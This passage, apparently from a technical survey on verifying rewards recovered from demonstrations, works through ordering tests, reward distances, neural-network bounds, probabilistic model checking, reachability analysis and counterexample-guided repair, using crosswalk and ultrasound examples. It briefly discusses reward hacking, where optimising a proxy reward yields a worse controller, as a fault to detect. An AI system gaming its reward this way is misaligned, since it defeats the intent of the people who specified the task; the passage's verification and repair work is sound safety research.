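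*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the checking. It writes the reward as an automaton, a diagram of states and the transitions between them, and uses the program UPPAAL to check it together with a model of the vehicle before training. One property is whether other rewards can make up for a loss of safety reward. When a property fails, UPPAAL returns a counterexample that shows the engineer what is wrong. This reward was also written by hand, and no published audit seems to apply all eight checks to recovered rewards.

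### When a few questions are enough

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) worked out when a few ordering tests are enough, rather than thousands. They compare a robot's reward with that of a person, who supplies the right answers.

They start from the consistent reward set, which contains every reward that makes a given controller optimal. It is too large to use as a test because it includes the all-zero reward, under which every other controller is optimal too. The aligned reward set is smaller. A reward belongs to it only if every controller that is optimal for that reward is also optimal for the person's. If both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, a reward with weights w is certain to be in the aligned set if

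w · (Φ(s, good action) − Φ(s, worse action)) > 0

for every state s and every such pair of actions. Here Φ gives the average discounted feature counts that follow when the robot takes the action and then behaves as the person would want. The strict inequality excludes the all-zero reward. Many of the conditions follow from others, and a linear programme can remove the redundant ones.

At the crosswalk, suppose that a requirement fixes the right action in three situations.

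| Situation | Right action | Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out once in 10,000 crossings | Slow | b > 40,000a | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A pedestrian steps out once in 100,000 crossings | Slow | b > 400,000a | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Open road with no pedestrians | Keep speed | a > 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The second and third conditions together imply the first, so checking those two is enough for all three situations. The checks are a trade-off test and a test of the sign of the delay weight. All three rewards would pass a test based only on the original crosswalk.

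The number of questions depends on what the robot can answer. If an engineer can see its reward weights, one question is enough. If the robot only reports the reward at chosen states, the engineer needs no more reports than there are features. Comparisons between runs can also be enough, and two were enough in one of Brown and colleagues' grid examples. If the robot only shows which action it would take, no test can prove exact alignment.

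The engineer who recovered a reward already has the robot's side of the comparison, but the right answers are hard to find because most people can't write down their own reward. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built a test from preferences between pairs of runs. With a simulated person, one test got every verdict right using six questions chosen from 100 answered preferences. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was right only 72% of the time, which is far too low for a safety check. Written requirements help because they determine some of the answers without relying on people to be consistent.

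The method also assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best action for its own reward, and that the person and the robot share features. The second assumption fails if the reward omits visibility, as in the earlier example of the driver who looks under the van. Brown and colleagues respond that the features can be as complex as necessary and that a neural network can learn them.

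An engineer can also check which features drive the score in a chosen situation. In *REVEALE*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) give the example of a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The recordings fit a reward for stopping for people with dogs, but also one for stopping for either people or dogs. The engineer can ask for an explanation of the score when someone is walking a dog. If the dog contributes almost nothing, the car may not stop for a dog on its own. The engineer then chooses the better of two explanations, and the program updates the reward. This can find faults in situations missing from the recordings, but someone has to think of a revealing question. Michaud, Gleave and Russell tried several ways of inspecting learned rewards in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), and warn that such methods can miss problems and give a false sense of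 security.

### Distances between rewards

A distance compares two whole reward functions with a single number. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rewards that differ only in scale or shaping are equivalent. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, first removes the shaping. It then scores a sample of transitions with both rewards and computes the correlation ρ between the scores. The distance is

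√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC ignores how likely each outcome is. Its users can therefore apply it without knowing the dynamics, but two rewards may be close and still lead to different actions.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances that account for the dynamics. Each one averages both rewards over the possible outcomes of each action, removes the shaping, rescales the results and measures the difference between them. The distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all controllers identically. The table compares the two methods at the crosswalk, with the STARC distance scaled so that opposite rewards are 1 apart.

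| Distance | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, on the 100 recordings | 0 | 1 |
| EPIC, on simulated crossings where the car slows in half and a pedestrian steps out in half | 0.00002 | 0.46 |
| STARC, a pedestrian once in 10,000 crossings | 0 | 0 |
| STARC, once in 40,000 | 1 | 0 |
| STARC, once in 100,000 | 0 | 1 |

In the simulated crossings, the collision penalties are so large that they dominate the correlation, and A and B look almost identical. But on a street where a pedestrian steps out once in 40,000 crossings, a controller built from A slows and one built from B keeps its speed. STARC can be used to tell A from B if the engineer computes it for that street. When it is computed for the original crosswalk, even A and C can't be told apart.

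Skalse and colleagues prove that their distances give both upper and lower bounds on regret. If the distance between two rewards is small, a change of controller that looks like an improvement under one can't be much worse under the other. If the distance is large, at least one such change is much worse. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. It was also 0.78 for DARD, an earlier distance introduced in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that tries to account for the dynamics. In a simulated robot arm with continuous motion, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates were about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards and 1.7 for opposite ones. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but an engineer couldn't use them as a pass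 mark.

The main obstacle to measuring a recovered reward's distance from the true reward is that the true reward is rarely known outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards recovered by different methods, since a large cluster of similar ones is more likely to be right. However, rewards fitted to the same recordings can all be wrong about a hazard missing from those recordings. It may be more useful to write a simple reference reward from the requirements and check where the recovered reward differs from it.

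### Why a small error can lead to a large loss

A recovered reward can have an arbitrarily small average error on held-out recordings and still produce a bad controller. Suppose the recordings visit some region at one step in 10,000, and the recovered reward is 10 points too high there and exactly right everywhere else. The average error is only 0.001 points per step. If no step outside the region can earn as much, the best controller for this reward will go to the region and stay there, however bad the region really is. If the recordings visit the region at one step in a million instead, the average error falls to 0.00001, but the controller does just as badly.

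Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a simulated robot that must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's runs, no more than the sampling error. Controllers trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for controllers trained on the true reward. The distance rose to 0.40 when measured on a mixture of expert and random runs, because the random movements took the robot to places that the expert never visited.

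They also prove that a small distance does limit the loss if the sample covers what the controllers will do. The regret is at most

16 × K × (typical size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where K is the largest factor by which the best controllers use a transition more often than it appears in the sample. If the new controller relies on a transition that is missing from the sample, K is infinite and there is no guarantee. Recordings of a careful expert are therefore a poor sample for this purpose, and the engineer should add simulated runs for every row of the coverage table.

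*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines reward hacking as the same problem. A substitute reward correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference controller, but optimising the substitute produces a controller that does worse than the reference.

Good behaviour during adversarial training is also weak evidence that the reward is correct. In the same maze, the controllers that AIRL trained alongside its two rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible. Controllers trained from scratch on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found similar failures in rewards learned from people's preferences, and argued that researchers should more often test rewards by retraining controllers from scratch.

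### Proving a bound over a whole region

Ordering tests check individual runs. A neural-network reward could pass a thousand of these tests and still give a high score somewhere between the tested runs. A neural-network verifier can prove a bound on the reward for every point in a region.

*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) describes the simplest technique, interval analysis. The engineer gives a range for each input, and the program works out the range of values that each layer can produce. Suppose the ultrasound robot's reward is a tiny network that depends on the contact force f:

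reward = max(0, f − 8) − max(0, f − 6)

The engineer wants to prove that the reward is at most −1 for every force from 10 to 12 N. The reward is the first term minus the second. The first term lies between 2 and 4 and the second between 4 and 6, so the program calculates an upper bound of 4 − 4 = 0, which is too high to prove the claim. The true reward is −2 throughout, but the program treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. Splitting the region at 11 N gives upper bounds of 3 − 4 = −1 in the lower half and 4 − 5 = −1 in the upper half, which completes the proof.

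More advanced verifiers split less often because they track how each layer depends on the input. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) carries linear bounds back through the network to its inputs. In this example, that would give (f − 8) − (f − 6) = −2 immediately. If the property is false, the search may find a force at which the reward is too high, and the engineer can add that case to the ordering tests.

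A bound on single steps is useful only if it also determines the ranking of whole runs. Suppose a run has at most 100 steps, there is no discounting, and every step outside the hazard region scores between −1 and 0. If the verifier proves that every step inside the region scores at most −101, then every run that enters the region scores below every run that stays out. This is a strong condition, and few fitted rewards would meet it without a deliberate change. With discounting, the penalty would have to be larger, because a hazard late in the run counts for less.

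No one appears to have published a proof of such a bound for a recovered reward. The closest work concerns controllers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) uses interval analysis with splitting on a network that controls a surgical robot as it pulls tissue aside. The same tools should work on a reward network with a few physical inputs, such as force, speed and distance. They would be much harder to use on a reward that takes camera images, because no simple range of pixel values corresponds to "a child behind a van".

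### What a passing reward leaves open

A reward can pass all these tests and still be wrong about a hazard that no one listed, because people supply the pairs, questions and regions. The optimisation program may find a high-scoring run that no test included. The tests also assume that the features are correct. If the car's software fails to register a collision, the reward won't penalise it, whatever the value of b.

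A wrong transition model can still make the controller unsafe. Suppose the engineer sets a = 0.1 and b = 500,000, which passes even the test that requires 4 million seconds. If the controller's model puts the pedestrian rate at one in 10 million, the average penalty is 0.05 for keeping speed and 0.4 for slowing, so the car always keeps its speed. At the true rate of one in 10,000, it has 100 times as many collisions as the requirement allows. The engineer would discover this only by checking the controller itself.

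## Checking the controller that the reward produces

A sound reward can still produce an unsafe controller. The crosswalk reward with a = 0.1 and b = 500,000 passed even the strictest trade-off test. But if an engineer trains a controller on it by trial and error over 10,000 simulated crossings, there is a 37% chance that no pedestrian ever steps out. Training then never penalizes keeping speed, so the controller learns to do it. A model with the wrong pedestrian rate has the same effect. Perception errors can also make the controller unsafe. If the car's software overlooks the parked van at 1 crossing in 50 and keeps speed there, the collision rate is twice the limit of one in a million, even if the car slows everywhere else.

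None of these faults shows up in the reward, so engineers have to check the behaviour separately. Probabilistic model checking computes how often a controller breaks a requirement, reachability analysis determines whether it can break one, and simulation search looks for examples of violations.

### Computing the chance of a violation

Once a controller fixes the action in each state, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance determines what happens next. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes how the open-source program Storm analyses such chains. The engineer supplies the states, the transition probabilities, the controller and a requirement written in probabilistic computation tree logic, and Storm solves a set of equations to find the probability of a violation.

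The chain needs to include only the states that this controller can reach. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how COOL-MC, a tool built on Storm, finds them. COOL-MC starts from the initial state, looks up the controller's action in each state it reaches, and adds only the states that can follow that action.

Suppose the chance of a collision within 1,000 crossings must be at most 0.1%:

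P≤0.001 [F≤1000 collision]

This is the limit of one collision in a million crossings in another form. The chain needs two states, "driving" and "collision", and each step is one crossing. Let q be the chance of a collision at one crossing and xₙ the chance of at least one within n crossings. Then:

x₀ = 0

xₙ₊₁ = q + (1 − q)xₙ

The controllers fitted with rewards A, B and C each maintain speed at 10% of crossings, and a pedestrian steps out at 1 in 10,000 crossings, so q is 0.00001. After 1,000 steps, x is 0.00995, or about 1%. All three controllers therefore exceed the limit on x by a factor of ten, as the expert did.

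For larger chains, the second line becomes a weighted sum over all possible next states, and the number of states multiplies with every quantity the engineer adds. In *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several tools on a model of factories that are each either working or on strike. None of the existing tools could solve it for more than 16 factories, which is about 65,000 combinations before counting the weather that affects them all. Their own program, which uses a graphics processor, was over 100 times as fast with 16 factories, but its running time still grows exponentially. Existing tools do better when each state leads to only a few others.

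The method also requires first dividing the road into discrete states. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model faithfully represents a robot's surroundings. The method therefore suits small, well-understood parts of a problem, such as deciding whether to slow at a crosswalk.

### The same controllers on other streets

A, B and C get the same result only because the check uses the pedestrian rate from the original crosswalk. This table gives the chance of a collision within 1,000 crossings at other rates.

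| A pedestrian steps out | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 crossings | 0.5% | 1.0% | Just under 0.1% |
| Once in 10,000 crossings | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Once in 100 crossings | Practically zero | Practically zero | 63% |

On the busy street, C fails badly, while A and B slow almost every time. On the quiet street, only C passes, because it slows at 90% of crossings whatever the danger. A check run only in the demonstrated conditions can't distinguish the three rewards, however precise it is, because the fit made their controllers behave identically there. The engineer has to repeat the check in the conditions where the car will operate, including those the coverage table lists as missing from the recordings.

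Even two extra streets may not be enough. Storm can treat a probability as unknown and divide its range into parts that satisfy a requirement and parts that violate it. The crosswalk is simple enough to solve by hand.

| Controller | Meets the requirement where a pedestrian steps out |
|---|---|
| A | Less than once in 590,000 crossings, or more than once in 4,500 |
| B | Less than once in 980,000 crossings, or more than once in 6,900 |
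| C | At most once in 100,000 crossings |

A and B fail on moderately quiet streets, where pedestrians are too rare to make the car slow reliably but common enough to use up the limit. An engineer who tested only a deserted street and a busy one would miss these failures.

These controllers choose actions at random in the fitted proportions. Versions that always take the action with the higher average return would all pass at the original crosswalk, so a check there can't distinguish the rewards either. On the quiet street, the versions built from A and B would have a 1% chance of a collision. Checks should use the exact version that will run in the car.

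### Bounding every state the system can enter

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system could be in one step later. It repeats this for as many steps as the requirement covers. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the controller is safe for that many steps from every initial state.

Suppose a car is 40 to 42 metres from a crosswalk and moving at 9 to 10 m/s, and a neural-network verifier has shown that the controller will brake at 2.5 to 3.5 m/s². One second later, the car is 31.25 to 34.75 metres from the crosswalk and moving at 5.5 to 7.5 m/s. The program then bounds the controller's output over these new ranges and repeats the calculation for the next second.

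As in the interval analysis of a reward network, the program treats these ranges as independent. But a car that is only 31.25 metres away must have started fast and braked gently, so its speed must be 7.5 m/s, not 5.5. The computed set therefore includes states the car can't reach, and this error grows with each step. Eventually the set may overlap the unsafe region even though no actual run would enter it, and the program then has to return "unknown". Splitting the initial set helps here too, as does representing the computed set with shapes that fit the true set more closely.

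For an annual competition, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*) ran four of the tools on 12 tasks with neural-network controllers. The table gives some of the results, with times in seconds. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe gap when the car ahead brakes | Verified, 3.2 | Verified, 2.9 | Verified, 0.1 | Verified, 0.5 |
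| Bring a pendulum into a target range | Verified, 4.1 | Verified, 0.6 | Violated, 0.03 | Verified, 4.1 |
| Hold a quadrotor at a set height | Verified, 33 | Verified, 3,466 | – | Unknown, 9.5 |
| Steer round an obstacle, ordinary training | Verified, 412 | Verified, 135 | – | Not verified |
| Steer round an obstacle, robust training | Verified, 2.3 | Verified, 22 | Verified, 33 | Verified, 7.6 |
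| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | Unknown, 95 | – | – | Unknown, 7.5 |

The first task is close to the following-distance rule. For five seconds after the car ahead brakes, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. Every tool proved this in a few seconds for a range of starting speeds and positions. The two obstacle tasks differ only in how the researchers trained the network. Training it on sets of states instead of single points made CORA's proof about 180 times faster, so an engineer who plans to verify a controller should probably consider verification when training it.

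The networks were small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. A controller that takes camera images is far larger. The tools verified essentially the same cases as in 2025. The docking task remains unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear speed limit.

Reachability analysis also doesn't account for how likely an outcome is. If a pedestrian may step out at any moment, every controller that ever keeps its speed could have a collision, so A, B and C all fail on every street. The method is more useful for requirements that should hold without exception, such as the 10 N force limit on an ultrasound probe.

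### A value function as a proof

A certificate is a function that gives each state a number, chosen so that a simple condition on single steps guarantees that the whole run meets a requirement. The proof therefore doesn't have to follow the system through the run. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning already computes suitable functions, provided the reward has the right form.

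Suppose an ultrasound robot must eventually lift its probe off the patient and keep it off. It gets a reward of 1 for every step after it has lifted the probe for good and 0 before that, with γ = 0.9. The value V, the discounted return from a state onwards, is 10 once the probe is off, and 9, 8.1 and 7.29 at one, two and three steps earlier. Over those steps, W = 10 − V runs 2.71, 1.9, 1, 0. W falls by at least 0.81 at every step until the probe is off, and it can never be negative, so the robot can't put off lifting the probe forever. The argument still works when outcomes are random, as long as W falls by some fixed amount on average. W is then a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average.

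The theorems cover every requirement that linear temporal logic can express. A program first translates the formula into one or more pairs of sets, which we can call triggers and responses. A run satisfies a pair if it either enters the trigger set only finitely often or enters the response set infinitely often. The conditions on W are:

- In a trigger state that isn't also a response state, W must fall by a fixed amount on average.
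- In a state that is neither, W must not rise on average.
- In a response state, W may do anything.

The engineer also needs an invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state and that the controller never leaves.

Abate and colleagues give two rewards that produce such a W. The first is 1 in response states and in states from which the run will never reach a trigger or response state again, though those last states are usually hard to identify. The second can be defined from the requirement alone. It is positive in response states and negative in the remaining trigger states, and discounting applies only at steps where the reward isn't zero. The proofs assume that the controller satisfies the requirement and that the expected wait, or the expected number of triggers before a response, has an upper bound.

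Both designs were tested on a 20 × 20 grid where a third of moves slip sideways. The tests used two controllers for each of eight requirements, one that satisfies it and one that doesn't. The certificates were valid for all eight good controllers and invalid for all eight bad ones. The model checker PRISM confirmed that the good controllers succeed with probability 1 and calculated success probabilities between 0.02 and 0.83 for the bad ones.

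Such a certificate requires a reward derived from the requirement, so the value function of a recovered reward does not qualify. An engineer would train the controller on the recovered reward, evaluate the same controller under the requirement's reward, and check the conditions on W. If they hold in every state of the invariant, the proof is valid wherever W came from. W can therefore be a neural network's approximation of the value function, although Abate and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

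The certificate proves that the controller satisfies a requirement with probability 1, so it can't show that a collision risk is below 0.1%. Other researchers have developed certificates that bound a probability, and the crosswalk example would need one of those.

### Searching a simulator for failures

The software in a commercial vehicle is too large for any of these proofs. Engineers can still run it in a simulator and search for conditions that make it fail. One failure proves that the controller can break the requirement in that simulator. If they find none, the controller may still break the requirement under conditions they didn't test.

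Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for failures in the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck, and the simulator adds random errors to the car's perceived position. In 2,000 runs with ordinary random errors, the truck never hit the car. By the 3/n rule, that shows with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below 0.15%.

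They then tried two kinds of directed search. Adaptive stress testing trains a second controller to choose the errors. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the error's probability, which favors plausible errors. A run without a collision ends in a penalty that grows with the closest distance between the vehicles. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its own samples.

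| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions than the diffusion method, but most followed a single pattern, and its errors were much less probable. The diffusion method found only nine collisions, but they were more varied. In four of them, the truck couldn't have braked hard enough to avoid the car. Warner and colleagues count the other five as failures of the planning software, and these are probably the most useful to an engineer.

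The percentages in the table measure how well each search works, but they are easily mistaken for crash rates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a critical review, faults some researchers for reporting failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes. It also describes a set of test scenarios in which only 4 were distinct, while 48 others differed in objects that did not affect how the car drove.

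Importance sampling turns a directed search into an estimate of the true rate. The engineer draws conditions x from a distribution q that makes failures common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure by its probability under the real distribution p:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (1 if run i fails, otherwise 0) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If a pedestrian steps out in half of the simulated crossings, each collision is given a weight of 0.0002, using the same correction as in fitting the reward. A controller that keeps its speed 10% of the times a pedestrian steps out will have about 100 collisions in 2,000 crossings. The estimated collision rate is then 100 × 0.0002/2,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate and has a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million crossings for the same precision.

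The estimate can be badly wrong if q leaves out one way of failing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains this problem for language models, and the same mathematics applies to cars. Suppose cyclists also emerge from behind the van, at 1 crossing in 50,000, and q produces one at only 1 crossing in a million. Each collision with a cyclist then has a weight of 20. Nearly every test of 2,000 crossings will contain no such collision and so underestimate the risk. A test that contains one will estimate the collision rate at about 1 in 100, roughly a thousand times too high. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a finite number of samples.

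Subset simulation is an alternative when no one knows a good q. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If 1 run in 10 brings the car within 5 metres of a pedestrian, 1 in 10 of those brings it within 3 metres, and so on through five levels ending in a collision, the collision rate is 1 in 100,000. A thousand runs at each level can be enough to estimate this rate. The method needs danger to increase gradually, so it wouldn't help much with a pedestrian who either steps out or doesn't. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, and said the main obstacle is scenarios with many variables.

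### From the model to the road or the patient

Every result so far concerns a model, so it applies to a real road only as far as the model's probabilities, dynamics and sensors are right. Small errors in the model can change the result a lot. Volk and colleagues use a children's board game in which the best strategy wins 63% of the time. When they let the probability of each face of the die vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the probability of winning ranged from 43% to 80%.

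The simplest way to measure the gap is to run the check over such a range. Suppose the traffic counts for the crosswalk show 100 pedestrians stepping out in a million crossings. The 95% range for the rate is then about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. For a controller that keeps its speed for 10% of those pedestrians, the chance of a collision within 1,000 crossings is between 0.8% and 1.2%, and the controller fails the check anywhere in that range. If the engineer had only the 100 expert recordings, the pedestrian rate could be anything up to 3% and the chance of a collision anything up to 95%, so the engineer couldn't tell whether the controller passes.

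Structural assumptions are harder to express as a range. In the pendulum task, three tools modeled the controller as updating its output 20 times a second and proved that it meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, modeled it as acting continuously and found that the same network violates the requirement. Another of the competition's tasks is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. Analysis of the network alone can't determine whether this system is safe at one initial descent rate, because the result depends on how the pilot responds. The system is safe if the pilot responds with average acceleration and unsafe if the pilot responds in the worst permitted way.

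In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) measure a learned dynamics model's prediction error on held-out data. They then run a reachability analysis that allows for any error up to that size at every step. If the controller fails, a second analysis works backwards from the unsafe region to find the starting states that are still safe. This is a good approach, but held-out data from dry roads don't measure the model's error on ice.

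Warner and colleagues handle sensors in a similar way. They give the sensor errors the largest spread that a safety specification would permit, and argue that any sensor meeting the specification should do at least as well. But this argument covers only the spread of the errors. Their model draws a new error at each step, whereas a real tracking system may misplace a car in the same direction for several seconds.

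In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a model built from about 17,000 patient records to check a controller that chooses fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The controller achieved the highest survival probability possible in the model. That probability is exact for the model, but the method cannot calculate an exact probability for a new patient. Gross found that the controller relied mainly on the doses it had already given and much less on how the patient's condition was changing, so it may do badly on patients unlike those in the records.

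The most direct check is to compare predictions with what happens in use, but by the 3/n rule a fleet would need about 3 million crossings without a collision to show that it meets the limit. At one crossing per car per hour, 1,000 cars driving day and night would need about four months, and any change to the software would restart the count.

Testing the parts of the model separately is much quicker. If the car slows at 300 blocked crosswalks in a row, the engineer can be 95% confident that it keeps its speed at no more than about 1% of blocked crosswalks. Multiplying this by the pedestrian rate of 1 in 10,000 gives the required one in a million. This assumes that the car's failures to slow are unrelated to where pedestrians step out. If its software overlooks vans mainly on narrow streets, and children mainly play there too, the true risk is higher. The engineer should therefore choose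 the 300 crosswalks from the streets where people step out most.

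## Correcting the reward or adding a guard when a check fails

When a controller fails a check, the cause may be a missing feature, a wrong weight, a wrong limit, poor training or a wrong transition model, and each needs a different repair. The most useful first step is to compare the failed controller's average return with that of any controller that meets the requirement, even a clumsy one. If the safe controller earns more, the reward already favours safe behaviour and the training went wrong. If it earns less, better training won't help, because even a perfect optimiser would rank the unsafe controller above the safe one.

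At the crosswalk, a car that always slows is safe. With a = 0.1 and b = 500,000, it averages a reward of −0.4 per crossing, compared with −50 for a car that keeps its speed, so a controller that learned to keep its speed is badly trained. On the quiet street, where a pedestrian steps out once in 100,000 crossings, slowing still averages −0.4 under reward A, but keeping speed averages −0.26, so the reward is at fault because it favors keeping speed. The engineer should compare the two behaviors using both the measured pedestrian rate and the rate in the controller's own model. If the two comparisons disagree, that suggests the model is wrong.

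| What the engineer finds | Likely fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No choice of weights puts every test pair in the right order | Missing feature | Add the feature and refit |
| Some weights pass every test, but the fitted ones don't | Wrong weight | Refit with the tests as conditions |
| The controller keeps within its limit and still breaks the requirement, or nothing can satisfy the limit | Wrong limit | Restate the limit from the requirement |
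| A safe controller earns a higher return than the trained one | Poor optimiser | Retrain with more hazardous situations |
| The safe controller earns more at the measured rates but less in the controller's model | Wrong transition model | Correct the model and retrain |

A wrong weight may be easy to repair because any weights that satisfy 0.0001b − 4a = 2.20 fit the recordings equally well. If the engineer adds the strictest trade-off condition, b = 4,000,000a, then a ≈ 0.0055 and b ≈ 22,200. This reward fits the driver as well as A, B and C do, and a controller that maximises its average return slows wherever pedestrians step out more than once in a million crossings.

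### Learning from counterexamples

Zhou and Li's method, first posted in 2017, repairs the reward and the controller together. A learning program produces a controller, a model checker tests it, and each failure changes the next reward. If the limit on the probability of entering an unsafe cell is 20%, a counterexample is a set of unsafe runs whose probabilities add up to more than 20%, and the program looks for the smallest such set. A single unsafe run doesn't show that the controller breaks the limit, because the limit allows some unsafe runs.

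The program then chooses reward weights w, of length at most 1, to make the following as large as possible in the least favourable case:

w · [k(µE − µ) + (1 − k)(µ′ − µC)]

Here µE holds the expert's feature counts, µ and µ′ those of safe controllers found so far, and µC those of a counterexample. The first term pulls the controller towards the expert and the second pushes it away from the failures. At k = 1 this is Abbeel and Ng's method. The loop runs as follows:

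1. Start with any controller that meets the requirement, such as one that never leaves the first cell. Set k = 1 and its lower bound to 0, and get a first candidate from Abbeel and Ng's method.
2. Check the candidate.
3. If it passes, stop if its feature counts are close enough to the expert's. Otherwise keep it, make the present k the new lower bound, and reset k to 1.
4. If it fails, store the counterexample and move k halfway towards the lower bound. If k is already almost there, stop and return the stored safe controller closest to the expert.
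5. Compute new weights, train a controller on them, and go back to step 2.

Zhou and Li prove that the resulting controller always meets the requirement and is at least as close to the expert as the starting controller is. In the worst case, the result is the starting controller itself.

| Controller in the grid | Chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps |
|---|---|
| Expert's own | 24.6% |
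| Learned from 10,000 safe demonstrations | 82.6% |
| Corrected, with a 20% limit | 19.0% |
| Corrected, with a 5% limit | 4.2% |

The demonstrations were all successes, so the program learned about the unsafe cells from the counterexamples. Under the 20% limit, the corrected reward for those cells was low, much like the true reward. Both corrected controllers are safer than the expert, which simple imitation could not have achieved.

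Two further experiments show the drawback. In the first, a cart must balance a pole for up to 200 steps without letting it tilt too far while the cart is off centre. In the second, an underpowered car must climb out of a valley within 66 steps without speeding near either hilltop. A dash means that Zhou and Li did not test that limit.

| Limit on violations | Cart-pole: violations | Steps balanced | Mountain car: violations | Steps to the top |
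|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 50% | – | – | 47.2% | 55 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | Never arrived |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | – | – |

Moderate safety limits reduce performance only slightly, but tight ones reduce it a lot. Some of that loss looks avoidable, since the last cart-pole controller had a violation rate far below the 5% allowed. Zhou and Li measured the steps in the simulator but took the violation rates from a model they built from sampled data, so the guarantee covers only that model. One round took about 1.4 seconds with 64 states and 57 seconds with 4,096, which is still very few states for a car controller.

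A corrected controller can also have a bad reward. Suppose the method starts from a car that always slows at the crosswalk, and measures delay in units of 4 seconds. Abbeel and Ng's step then produces a controller that keeps speed, which fails the check. Every run in the counterexample has no delay and one collision. With k = 0.5, the new weights are proportional to +0.45 per unit of delay and −0.5 per collision. The car slows again and passes the check, but only because delay increases its reward. The engineer should therefore run the ordering tests on the corrected reward before using it elsewhere.

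*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) describes a similar loop for controllers that observe only part of the situation, for example when a van blocks a car's view. The loop also uses sets of paths as counterexamples, and any controller it returns meets the safety specification in the model.

### Repairing only what failed

Sometimes a reward is mostly sound and only needs a correction. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025) keep a hand-written reward and add a correction learned from people's preferences between runs. They note that correcting a few transitions may be enough to restore the best behaviour, and their method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The same approach should suit a recovered reward that is wrong about one hazard.

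If the reward is right and the training is at fault, the engineer can leave the reward alone. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) studied cart-pole with a reward of one point for every step before a violation, which covers the safety rule completely. They tested six controllers with nearly perfect returns and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, a failure that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss.

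One method retrains a controller on situations that lead to failure. A reachability program finds a region where the rule breaks, then traces it back through earlier steps, because the controller can't learn to balance a pole that has already fallen. Half of the retraining runs start in these earlier regions. The other half start normally so that the controller can still do the ordinary task.

On a version of mountain car that required reaching the top within 200 steps, 53 of 60 attempts ended with a proof covering every starting position. Retraining from ordinary starts alone produced 46 such proofs, so the counterexamples helped, but most of the improvement came from the extra training. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, while the average return fell from 496 to 423. The checker never completed a full proof for a cart-pole controller, mostly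 because it ran out of memory. The method also needs known dynamics and controllers in the form of decision trees, which are much easier to verify than neural networks.

### Putting the requirement into the fit

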